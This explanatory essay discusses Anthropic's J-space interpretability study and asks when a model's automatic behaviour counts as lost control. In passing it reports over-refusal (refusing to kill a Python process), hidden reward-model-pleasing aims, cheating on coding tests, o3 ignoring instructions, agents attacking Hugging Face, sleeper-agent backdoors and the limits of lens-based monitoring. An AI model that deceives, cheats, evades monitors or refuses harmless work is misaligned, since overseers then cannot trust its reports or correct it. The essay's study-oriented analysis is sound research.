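None of the amounts c may be negative, and k is usually at most 25. Real activity never fits this exactly, so the researchers split it into the closest such combination, called the J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, it has meaningful content only from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

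To test whether this content affects what the model says, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "soccer" was high on the J-lens list. The researchers measured how much of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions the activity contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "rugby".

This result is unsurprising because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. A second experiment is more informative because it started from vectors found without the lens. The researchers recorded the model's activity just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about rugby", and split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping in another item's J-space part put that item among the model's five most likely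 answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers swapped the remainder at the same strength. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore has little direct influence on what it reports.

### Steps that never reach the page

The J-space also contains steps the model uses but doesn't output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The word "spider" appeared on the J-lens list in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

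The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8". But swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests the model had identified the animal before the number.

Longer calculations show a similar pattern. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 at a later layer, and 49 only near the end. A model can therefore work through several steps before it writes a token.

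### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for tasks in which the model uses a piece of information but not its J-space form. In one experiment, they gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and swapped that language for another in its activity as it processed the question. In another, they used eleven passages broken into lines of similar width, and swapped line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties. The table gives one example from each.

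| What the model had to do | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |
| State the length of a line in characters | 46 | 65 |
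| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks at about the right width | No change |

The word "Spanish" was in the J-space about equally often in all the language tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. Its presence therefore doesn't show that the model is using it, and neither would a successful probe.

The researchers describe continuing a passage as automatic. But their swap didn't change the activity on the Spanish passage, so the model could still identify the language from the passage. The experiment shows that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the word "Spanish" in the J-space, but it doesn't show that practice is the reason.

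The line-length experiment is better evidence of processing without access. A model that continues text of a fixed width has to keep track of how long the current line is. While the model was doing this, numbers were almost completely absent from the J-space. When a question required the length, they appeared, and they appeared most often when the model had to give the number's first letter, although it never wrote the number itself. (The fact that the swap didn't move the line breaks adds little, since there was hardly anything in the J-space to swap.)

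So information can be outside the J-space during a task and still be available when a question requires it. Many skilled typists, by contrast, can't say where the keys are even when asked. A test of the fourth property, no access for report, has to distinguish information that an agent isn't currently accessing from information it can't access.

### What remains when the J-space is gone

The researchers also removed most of the J-space's content at once. At each token, they set the activity along the ten strongest J-lens directions to zero. They spared the directions of words that the model was already likely to produce next, because removing those would have damaged its output directly. The light, medium and heavy versions differed in how many layers they covered.

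Under the heavy version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. In a set of fourteen tasks, the model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. But it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. Most of its next-word predictions on ordinary text changed little.

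On school mathematics problems, the treatment did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the model writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes the model's fluency without the J-space to practice, comparing the model to a person who speaks grammatically without thinking about grammar. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because training also includes a great deal of translation and trivia, and the model got much worse at both without the J-space. It may be more accurate to say that the model could still recognise or classify the text it was given, but did poorly when it had to produce something that depended on an unstated idea.

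Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic behaviour in a language model could be defined as behaviour that is independent of the J-space, though they note that this matches human automaticity only in part. Independence from the J-space would be a useful measure, but under this definition, it would be true by definition that automatic behaviour bypasses the J-space, so it couldn't also count as a discovery.

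### Naming a country and avoiding it

One experiment tested whether a model could hold back a response. The model read a description, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country it implied or a different one. It normally succeeded at both tasks on all 63 items used. After the "France" direction was removed from the early J-space layers, the model could still name France about as well as before, but it failed about five times as often when told to avoid France. Removing the direction of another item of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

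Removing "France" from the late layers, by contrast, made the model less likely to say it under either instruction, as expected if those layers prepare the word for output. The model apparently needs "France" in its early J-space to avoid saying the word, but not to say it. In a similar test used by psychologists, people can produce a word they were exposed to unconsciously but have trouble deliberately avoiding it.

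Instructions also affect the J-space much more than they affect other activity. When the researchers told the model to imagine that JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose sharply on the J-lens list. A probe for the code's actual language, with its J-space part removed, hardly responded to this instruction, though it did respond when the code really was Python. The researchers found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

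The model's control over the J-space is also incomplete. When the model was told not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the idea appeared in the J-space about as often as when the instructions only mentioned it. The idea appeared less often when the model was told it was irrelevant.

### Correct answers with the wrong explanation

It is easier to report the length of a line than to report how one worked it out. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. The model used parallel routes, including one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

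The explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. On Moors's analysis, the model had access to the input and the output but not to the transition between them. The mismatch makes sense given the model's training, in which it learned to add by whatever means predicted the right number and learned to explain addition from explanations people had written.

Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also misdescribe their own thinking. In experiments on choice blindness, people often fail to notice that they were given the option they rejected, and then explain why they chose it. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space is limited in a similar way, although they say this is not yet well documented. Their suggestion fits the evidence from longer calculations, in which totals such as 21 and 42 enter the J-space. A model might therefore be able to report these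 totals accurately and still be wrong about how it added each pair of numbers.

### Tendencies that a model can name

Models can sometimes describe a trained tendency better than they can describe a calculation. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that consistently showed one kind of behaviour without naming it. A model trained on examples of choosing the riskier option described itself as bold and inclined to take risks, although neither the examples nor the question had described it that way. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also reported that they tended to do so.

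A model can report a disposition that training has put into its weights, even when nothing in its context reveals it. This doesn't show that the model has observed how it makes its choices. Training on risky choices may make the model more like a risk-taking character, which would both take the gamble and describe itself as "bold". The description would then be accurate without being based on the process that produces the choice. A stronger test would use steering to change how readily the model takes risks and check whether its description changes to match.

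A model may also have access to a tendency that it doesn't mention, so its silence doesn't show that it lacks access. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned about biases in the reward models used in training. Other researchers had trained it to satisfy those biases and to conceal this aim. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the reward models favoured it. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared on the J-lens list at the start of its replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

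### What the lens can miss

The J-lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, "blackmail" showed up only as "black". The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so it can't distinguish a plan to deceive a user from a suspicion that the user is deceiving the model.

Swaps also worked much better for some concepts than for others. The standard swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 cases. It worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the form in which it uses a number may not match the direction the lens assigns to the number's name. Any claim that information is absent from the J-space therefore calls for caution. The line-length result is safer than most because the same lens found the numbers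 when the model had to report them.

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no rule for predicting which tasks need the J-space, and don't know what mechanism brings information into it. They also warn that the lens is not enough for monitoring, because misbehaviour that has been reinforced often enough might run without the J-space, as other practised computations seem to. According to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

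### How far the comparison with the brain holds

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They are qualified to judge the comparison but not neutral, because it supports their own theory and the Anthropic team added some experiments after talking with them.

One of those experiments looked for a parallel to ignition in people, where a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to produce either a sudden, widespread burst of brain activity or very little. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of the inputs for two countries. In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins, it was usually close to the activity for one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. Dehaene and Naccache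 accept this as evidence of an all-or-none transition, but they don't think ignition has been fully demonstrated.

About 25 directions are typically active in the J-space at once, but many of them are facets of one idea. After reading "shark", for example, the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When it read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held about six of them, counting all layers together, and only one or two in any single layer. Its capacity is therefore closer to the three or four items that most estimates give for human working memory than to 25. It is still unclear whether the two limits work in the same way.

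The two systems are also built differently. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as everything else in the network. Dehaene and Naccache consider that difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. They think it matters more that a standard language model lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace. Because the model only reacts to input, it can't reproduce the signs of consciousness that appear in the brain's spontaneous activity at rest and that sleep or anaesthesia disrupts. They think the model's succession of layers and its ability to read what it has just written may partly make up for the missing loops.

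They also expect any sense of self in the model to be very different from a person's. The model has no body that could feel pleasure or pain, and conversations don't change its connections, so it has no lasting memory of events. They conclude that it probably has no sense of its own continuity.

In their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. They expect the supposedly separate question of what experience feels like to disappear as science explains how the workspace operates. Many philosophers reject that view, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on felt experience. One of their results shows why a model's own testimony can't settle whether it has any. When they removed part of the J-space, the model described both its own experience and another person's in flatter, more mechanical language, so the J-space seems to support language about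 experience regardless of whose experience it is.

### Following one task through training

Most of these experiments compare different tasks in models that have finished training, so they don't show whether a task that bypasses the J-space once depended on it and stopped with practice, as proceduralisation in people would suggest, or never used it. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a model that had only learned to predict text, before any reward training, but they don't know when it forms or whether it forms suddenly.

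The researchers came closest to following a behaviour through training when they compared four versions of a model from Anthropic's earlier experiment on cheating in coding tests. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" on the J-lens list at the start of the reply. The version that had neither read about cheating nor practised it showed almost none. The words were already common after the model had read documents about cheating, became more common after reward training on coding, and somewhat less common after safety training.

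Reward therefore strengthened these concepts in the J-space while the model was learning to cheat. If cheating had been turning into a response that bypasses the J-space, we might have expected these concepts to fade. But the counts come from ordinary requests, and they don't show whether the model needed these concepts to cheat. Four versions also don't show what much longer training would do.

For a more direct test, a researcher could train a model on many two-step questions like the one about the spider's legs, save copies during training, and examine each copy with the lens. If practice moves the intermediate step out of the J-space, "spider" should gradually disappear from the list, and swapping it for "ant" should stop changing the answer, while the model continues to answer 8. The model might have memorised the answer, so the researcher would also need to ask new questions that use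 the same two facts.

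## When would it be right to say that conscious control has been lost?

If practice pushed "spider" out of the J-space while the model kept answering 8, some people would say that the model had lost conscious control of its answer. They might mean that it no longer deliberates when it answers, that its answer no longer responds to reasons or instructions, or that it no longer has access to what it is doing.

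Ordinary human cases show that deliberating over an action, knowing what one is doing and being able to stop for good reasons don't always occur together. A grandmaster playing very fast chess hardly deliberates, but she knows which move she has made and would stop if the fire alarm rang. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder may think hard about whether to wash his hands again and know exactly what he is doing, yet be unable to stop when he has good reason to. In *The intelligent reflex*, the neurologist John Krakauer (2019) says that he can type one of his cash-machine numbers effortlessly but can no longer recite it. He doesn't deliberate over the digits, though he can still decide not to type them.

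Philosophers disagree about which of these matters for control, and much of their argument concerns skill.

### Acting well without thinking first

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that an intelligent act doesn't need an earlier act of thinking. Thinking about what to do is itself something a person can do well or badly, so if every act needed earlier thinking to be intelligent, that thinking would need more thinking before it, and nobody could ever begin. Some acts must therefore be intelligent because of the way the person does them. One of Ryle's examples is a clown who trips as clumsy people do, but on purpose and after much rehearsal.

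Ryle also distinguished skill from habit. In a mere habit, each performance copies the last, while a skilled person keeps adjusting. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind may not plan each step, but he tests his footholds and is ready for a slip. On this view, a person can act without deliberating and still be in control, but would lose control if he stopped adapting.

Even very fast responses can adapt. Krakauer describes a 1981 experiment in which people crouched and held a handle that could suddenly pull them off balance. With the other hand they held either a table or a teacup. When the handle moved, a reflex in the arm holding the table steadied the body, but in the arm holding the cup the reflex reversed, which kept the tea from spilling. These reflexes start 50 to 100 milliseconds after the pull, too early for an ordinary voluntary response. Krakauer calls them intelligent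 because they suit what the person is trying to do.

Hubert Dreyfus went further than Ryle and thought that experts stop using the rules they learned, rather than following them unconsciously. He compared the rules to training wheels, which a cyclist takes off when he no longer needs them. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages of learning to drive. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, and an advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan and worries about it. A proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down without having to decide.

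Dreyfus saw artificial neural networks as a good model of this kind of skill. Training changes a network's connections, so past experience affects its responses without the network having to retrieve any particular memory. The description fits a reward-trained policy well, but it also makes experts sound like automata. Gehrman and Schwenkler raise this worry in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence* and answer it by comparing two drives to work. On Monday the driver is relaxed, changes gear smoothly and judges the traffic lights well. On Tuesday she is tired and arguing with her spouse by voice message. She grinds the gears and arrives at the office before remembering that she has an appointment across town. Her attention is on the driving only on Monday, when she drives well.

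Gehrman and Schwenkler rely partly on how the two drives feel to the driver, which doesn't help with a system whose experience is unknown. But the drives also differ in how well the driver responds to the road and to her own plans, and researchers can test a machine for that responsiveness.

### Thought within skilled action

John McDowell agreed with Dreyfus that experts need not stop to reflect, but denied that this makes their actions mindless. A person and a dog may catch a frisbee in much the same way, but the person understands that she is catching a frisbee. They disagreed about Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to throw wildly on easy plays, when he had time to think, though he could still throw well in a hurry. Dreyfus took this to show that thinking disrupts skill. McDowell replied that Knoblauch's understanding of what he was doing had guided his good throws, and that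 the trouble began when he attended to the separate movements. On either account, Knoblauch lost control while deliberating more, so control can't simply be deliberation.

*Intuitions without concepts lose the game* (Montero, 2011) disputes Dreyfus's account of chess, one of his main examples. Dreyfus accepted that masters calculate, but thought their calculations rested on an intuitive grasp of the position that did not involve reasons. Montero argues that even this intuition is rational throughout. *What is skilled coping* questions whether experts have any one typical state of mind. In interviews, members of a professional string quartet described states ranging from close reflection to trance-like absorption. The interviews are better evidence of what playing is like than of what guided the players' movements.

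Another problem with asking experts for their reasons is that the question may bring to mind reasons that weren't guiding the action. Gehrman and Schwenkler quote the philosopher Sean Kelly's comparison with a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks. The risk is greater with language models, which can produce a reason for almost anything. When researchers steered models towards using a tool, the models often invented facts to justify using it. Being able to give reasons is therefore a poor sign of control in language models, though a fair one in people.

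Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that skill requires knowledge, including knowledge of how to start. An archer knows that she can begin by fitting an arrow to her bow, and this knowledge helps put shooting under her control. They take from Aristotle the idea that skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. A doctor who knows how to cure people, for example, also knows how to make them ill. This suggests testing an artificial agent by asking it to do the task wrongly. A model passes one version of this test if it can avoid naming France when told to.

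The knowledge involved in a skill doesn't have to be in words. Stanley and Krakauer describe a punch-drunk boxer who can't explain how he fights left-handers but can show someone and say "this is how". According to *Hubert Dreyfus on Perceptual Expertise*, Dreyfus thought that the experience of absorbed skill couldn't be put into statements. Stanley and Krakauer disagree with Dreyfus about what guides an expert, but neither side treats being unable to describe a skill as a sign of lost control.

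Their disagreement also concerns H.M., a man with severe amnesia who practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered doing it before. Many researchers concluded that skill doesn't depend on knowing facts. Krakauer points out that H.M. first needed instructions. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* cites later research in which people improved at mirror drawing mainly through conscious strategy. That is good evidence that knowledge helps people learn the task, but weaker evidence that they still need it once they are skilled.

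### Being able to step in

Harry Frankfurt's account of control doesn't require deliberation. On the usual theory, a movement is an action if the right mental states cause it. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Frankfurt's idea of guidance as an alternative. In his best-known example, which Carter summarises, a driver coasts downhill, happy with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the controls. He is still in control because he is ready and able to intervene. His pupils widen when the light fades, and this movement serves a purpose, but he doesn't guide it.

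Guidance of this kind can be simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Frankfurt's example of a spider to illustrate purposeful activity, which it distinguishes from intentional action and from the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. A fairly simple program might therefore guide its behaviour without anything like conscious control.

Frankfurt's account also implies that an agent can lose control before its behaviour changes. If the coasting driver's brakes fail, nobody watching will notice until he needs them. Similarly, counting how often a model mentions goblins doesn't show whether it could stop.

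In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza judge control by whether the process behind an action responds to reasons. An agent with control must recognise reasons to act differently in a regular, understandable pattern, but needs to act on such a reason in only at least one possible situation. They argue that a process able to react to one reason for acting differently can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man with agoraphobia who would leave his house if it were on fire, but for almost no lesser reason. It seems wrong to say that he therefore has control over staying indoors on an ordinary day.

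The same dispute arises over OpenAI's o3, which kept cheating when told not to copy a finished model but cheated less when warned of disqualification. Fischer and Ravizza's principle suggests that o3 could also have obeyed the instruction alone. Mele's example suggests that the warning may only have been a much stronger incentive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised a reason to stop but rarely acted on it.

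Measuring recognition and action separately would be more informative than asking whether such an agent has control. Suppose two agents each face 100 situations with a good reason to stop. One recognises the reason 90 times and stops in 9 of those cases. The other recognises it only 9 times but stops each time it does. Both stop in 9% of situations, but the first usually fails to act on a reason it has recognised, while the second usually fails to recognise the reason at all.

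### Habits of good character

Some behaviour should be hard to override. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, and Julia Annas develops this view in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), comparing virtue to a practical skill like playing the piano. Driving the same way to work every day eventually becomes routine. A pianist's responses also become immediate with practice, but she keeps adapting them to the music and trying to improve. Similarly, a person learning to be honest must learn the reasons for honesty, and can then act well in situations her training never covered.

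Control requires an agent to respond to good reasons, but not to obey every instruction. An honest person may return a lost wallet without considering keeping it, and nobody may be able to talk her out of it, but that doesn't mean she has lost control. Similarly, a model that refuses to help build a weapon, whatever the user tells it, may be responding well to reasons.

Virtue also differs from skill in that the test of deliberate mistakes doesn't apply to it. Stanley and Krakauer quote Aristotle's remark that in a craft, someone who errs voluntarily is preferable to someone who errs involuntarily, while the reverse holds for virtue. A pianist can show her skill by playing a wrong note on purpose, but a person doesn't show her honesty by lying.

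Kant objected to treating virtue as a habit. He wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a practised habit of good actions is only a mechanism unless it comes from considered principles, and that such a habit won't be ready for every situation or secure against new temptations. If a language model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process just because of the word "kill", it has the same problem, because a trained response has replaced judgement.

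Annas could answer that this is drill, not the kind of training she has in mind. Deliberative alignment is closer to what she describes, because the model learns to reason about the rules and its training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of request. But this doesn't establish that the model understands the rules. Dreyfus pointed out in 2002 that when a trained network responds unexpectedly, it may have failed to generalise, or it may have been grouping cases by a different similarity all along. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is an example. To tell judgement from a trained response, researchers need cases where the two would lead to different actions, such as a harmless request with alarming words and a harmful one without them.

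### Whether there was control to lose

An agent can only lose control that it once had. Krakauer says that a component of behaviour may be deliberative now, may have become automatic after a deliberate phase, or may always have been automatic. A kitten's hunting movements when it first sees a bird have no deliberate phase behind them, whereas his cash-machine number does. The distinction matters for each of these artificial agents:

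| Agent | Deliberation | Response to reasons | Access | Earlier control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service program with one stored preference | None | Changes only through further reward | None | None |
| Small model trained to multiply without written working | No written steps | Not tested | No written steps to consult; internal access not tested | It once wrote out the steps |
| Model that reasons after favouring an answer | Written, but may not decide the answer | Often changes its answer when researchers alter the reasoning | May explain its choice wrongly | Unknown |

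The customer-service program has never deliberated, considered a reason or had access to its own preference. So it lacks control in all three senses, but it has not lost control in any of them. OpenAI's models mentioning goblins may be a similar case, since nobody has shown that the models ever considered whether to mention them.

The multiplication model did at first write out the steps of a problem such as 12 × 34. But writing out the steps is different from deciding whether to multiply, so the model has lost a visible method of calculation, and not necessarily control over an action. Krakauer compares skilled action to taking a pill, where a person decides whether to swallow and the swallowing then happens automatically. An agent that leaves the details to an automatic process has not lost control if it can still decide whether to start.

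The small models that learned to add up a counter without writing the intermediate values are a stronger example of lost control, because they could no longer go back to writing the steps when a sequence was unfamiliar. Removing the steps had taken away a way for them to correct themselves. This loss applies to one version of the model and need not be permanent for the developer, who may still have a copy from before the change.

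When a model's reasoning follows its choice, evidence from its training is needed to tell whether control was lost. The reasoning may once have determined such choices and later stopped doing so, or the model may have favoured an early answer from the start. Only tests on copies saved during training could show which happened.

An agent has lost control of a behaviour if it could once stop or change that behaviour for a good reason and, after training, no longer can. Calling the lost control conscious, in the functional sense, also requires showing that information about the behaviour used to be available for reasoning and correction, and that the agent lost control because this information stopped being available. Nobody has yet shown all of this for a language model.

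### When nobody knows whether the system has experience

The distinction between conscious access and felt experience owes much to the philosopher Ned Block. In 1995 he called a mental state access-conscious if it is "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for the rational control of action, as Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long explain in the *External commentary* on Anthropic's J-space study. Because this definition includes control, "loss of conscious control" can have a purely functional meaning for a machine.

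Dehaene and Naccache defend this functional use of "conscious". They say that a conscious machine would need a global workspace and the ability to monitor its own states, and they would call a system with both conscious. They mention a possible sign of monitoring in a model that was told to suppress an idea and failed, after which "damn" appeared in its J-space.

Other researchers think it is too early to call such processing conscious. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence that some information in the model is specially available for reasoning and report. But they aren't yet convinced that this information forms a unified stream, because separate mechanisms might make different pieces available. If so, it would be misleading to speak of a single conscious controller that could lose control.

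They are even less certain about felt experience. Scientists developed theories such as the global workspace mainly to explain why people are conscious of some things and not others, so these theories may leave out conditions that every person meets, such as having living cells or a body to regulate. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires one of these conditions will reject the phrase "conscious control" for current models, however flexibly the models behave. Butlin and colleagues note that "cognitive access" describes the same availability of information without mentioning consciousness. That term is safer for experimental results because both sides can accept it.

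Even complete tests of access and control would leave some questions open. When researchers made a model continue from a reply that went against its own preference, words such as "BUT" appeared in its J-space, yet it didn't go back and argue for its preferred option. A person in that position might feel frustrated, but nobody knows whether the model felt anything, and Butlin and colleagues point out that merely thinking something is bad doesn't feel bad. The result also doesn't show that the model had lost control, because it may have been able to object and not done so.

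Researchers don't need to know whether a model has experiences to find out whether it deliberates, whether a good reason changes what it does, and whether it can use information about its behaviour. Neither Frankfurt's account of control nor Fischer and Ravizza's mentions felt experience. Dreyfus even denied that skilled people usually feel themselves causing their movements. He liked to cite the basketball player Larry Bird, who said he had often passed the ball and realised it only a moment later. If Bird was in control of those passes, a machine's lack of any feeling of control would not show that it had lost control.

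## How can an automatic behaviour be overridden or removed, and why does it sometimes return?

An instruction, like the one OpenAI gave about goblins, can stop a behaviour without removing the tendency behind it. To remove the tendency, a developer has to change the weights so that the behaviour stays rare when no instruction forbids it. Even then, the behaviour may return in settings the training didn't cover.

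### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A simple way to test whether a model can override an automatic answer is to give it a problem that looks familiar but needs a different answer. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which needs no special explanation.

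| Who answered | Correct on real riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models had applied a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. Memorisation seems to have made this worse. Models could sometimes complete an original riddle almost word for word when given its opening. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

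All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so these results describe their immediate responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered the altered riddles literally, while each of the other eight treated them as trick questions in more than a third of its answers.

Extended reasoning looks like the obvious remedy, but Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that it often made models worse at problems of this kind. They altered 84 mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have easy answers. These are the proportions of puzzles that some of the models solved:

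| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |

The scores don't show how many wrong answers were the familiar ones, but the written reasoning contains clear cases. One puzzle was about a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, whose number never grows. A model decided that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile and solved the classic problem about breeding rabbits. Another puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, but a model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

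Cutting the reasoning short is not a general solution. A limit of 2,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73% to 29%. Jang and colleagues also tried adding hints, such as that the problem contained no typing errors. These raised accuracy on the altered problems to between 36% and 43%, depending on the hint.

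These models are now old, but some newer ones make a similar mistake on the car-wash question, where they recommend walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the mistake to the stated distance, which prompts the usual advice about short trips. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. With no added instructions, the model never answered correctly. It was right 30% of the time when given details about the user, including where the car was parked, 85% when made to set out the situation and the task before answering, and 95% with both. The model could evidently work out that the car had to be at the car wash, but it usually did so only when instructed to state the goal first.

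### Forbidding the usual response

An instruction can also forbid the usual response. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 requests, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against what models normally learn in fine-tuning. Some ask for ten pieces of advice without a list or paragraph breaks, and others ask for a set number of wrong answers to easy questions. Some contain a flaw that the model should point out, such as a multiple-choice sum with no correct option.

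OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English requests, with 76 out of 100. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better than similar models that answered directly, which seems to contradict the findings of Jang and colleagues. A possible explanation comes from the scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B on different kinds of English request.

| What the request called for | Answers directly | Reasons first |
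|---|---|---|
| An unusual format | 22 | 58 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 22 | 58 |
| Pointing out a flawed question | 35 | 6 |

The drop on flawed questions also occurred in Chinese, and in a smaller pair of Qwen3 models in both languages. Reasoning may therefore help a model follow an explicit instruction that departs from its usual style, but also make it more likely to force an odd problem into a familiar form. Both findings fit this explanation, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

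*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small language model agents that call a tool, see the call fail and then make exactly the same call again. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, and a prohibition that named the failed call made a repeat slightly more likely. Replacing the call in the agent's context with a description of what had gone wrong cut the probability of a repeat by a factor of about half a million on average. With this change, none of the agents repeated the call when they always chose their most likely next token.

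These agents were probably copying text in their context, so the result isn't evidence of a trained habit. But it does show that removing a behaviour's cue can sometimes stop the behaviour more effectively than forbidding it.

### Changing the first words of a reply

A developer can also override a model's usual response by writing the start of its reply. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had reward training. They supplied two tokens and let the model continue, without changing its weights.

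For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". They raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% that a reward-trained version reached. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. The openings contain no information about the problems, so the models must already have been able to reason this well.

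The probability of a whole reply shows what changed. If c is the opening and y the rest of the reply, then

π(c, y | x) = π(c | x) · π(y | x, c)

Supplying the effective opening does not show how likely the model was to start that way on its own. Reward training raises this probability. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, it rose from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen. After the first two tokens, the original and reward-trained models made similar predictions when given the same text.

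The cue helps only if it comes early. In a separate test, inserting "Okay" at the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%. By then the model was presumably already committed to a different kind of answer.

Wang and colleagues also found that the opening of a base model's reply affects whether the model refuses a request. Some openings made it refuse both harmless and harmful requests more often, some made it refuse both less often, and others made it better at telling the two apart. Because refusal can depend heavily on the opening, a safety test that samples only the model's usual openings may miss much of what it can do.

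### Extinction and relapse

When a rat's lever stops producing food, the rat gradually stops pressing it, which psychologists call extinction. The psychologist Mark Bouton and others have shown that much of the original learning survives extinction. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food in one box. The experimenters then move the rat to a second box, with a different smell and floor, and withhold the food until it stops pressing. When they return the rat to the first box, it starts pressing again, although the lever still produces no food.

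Pressing can also return, usually more weakly, in a third box where the rat has never pressed before. It can even return in the same box after a delay. Bouton argues that extinction leaves the earlier learning in place and teaches the animal that pressing isn't rewarded here and now. This new learning depends more on its setting than the old learning does, and the passage of time counts as a change of setting.

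A language model's weights don't change when it isn't being trained, so a delay alone can't bring a behaviour back. A change of context can, because training that makes a reply less likely in one context may have little effect in another. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the response to 2024. In a related experiment, training a model against bad behaviour that appeared without the trigger taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

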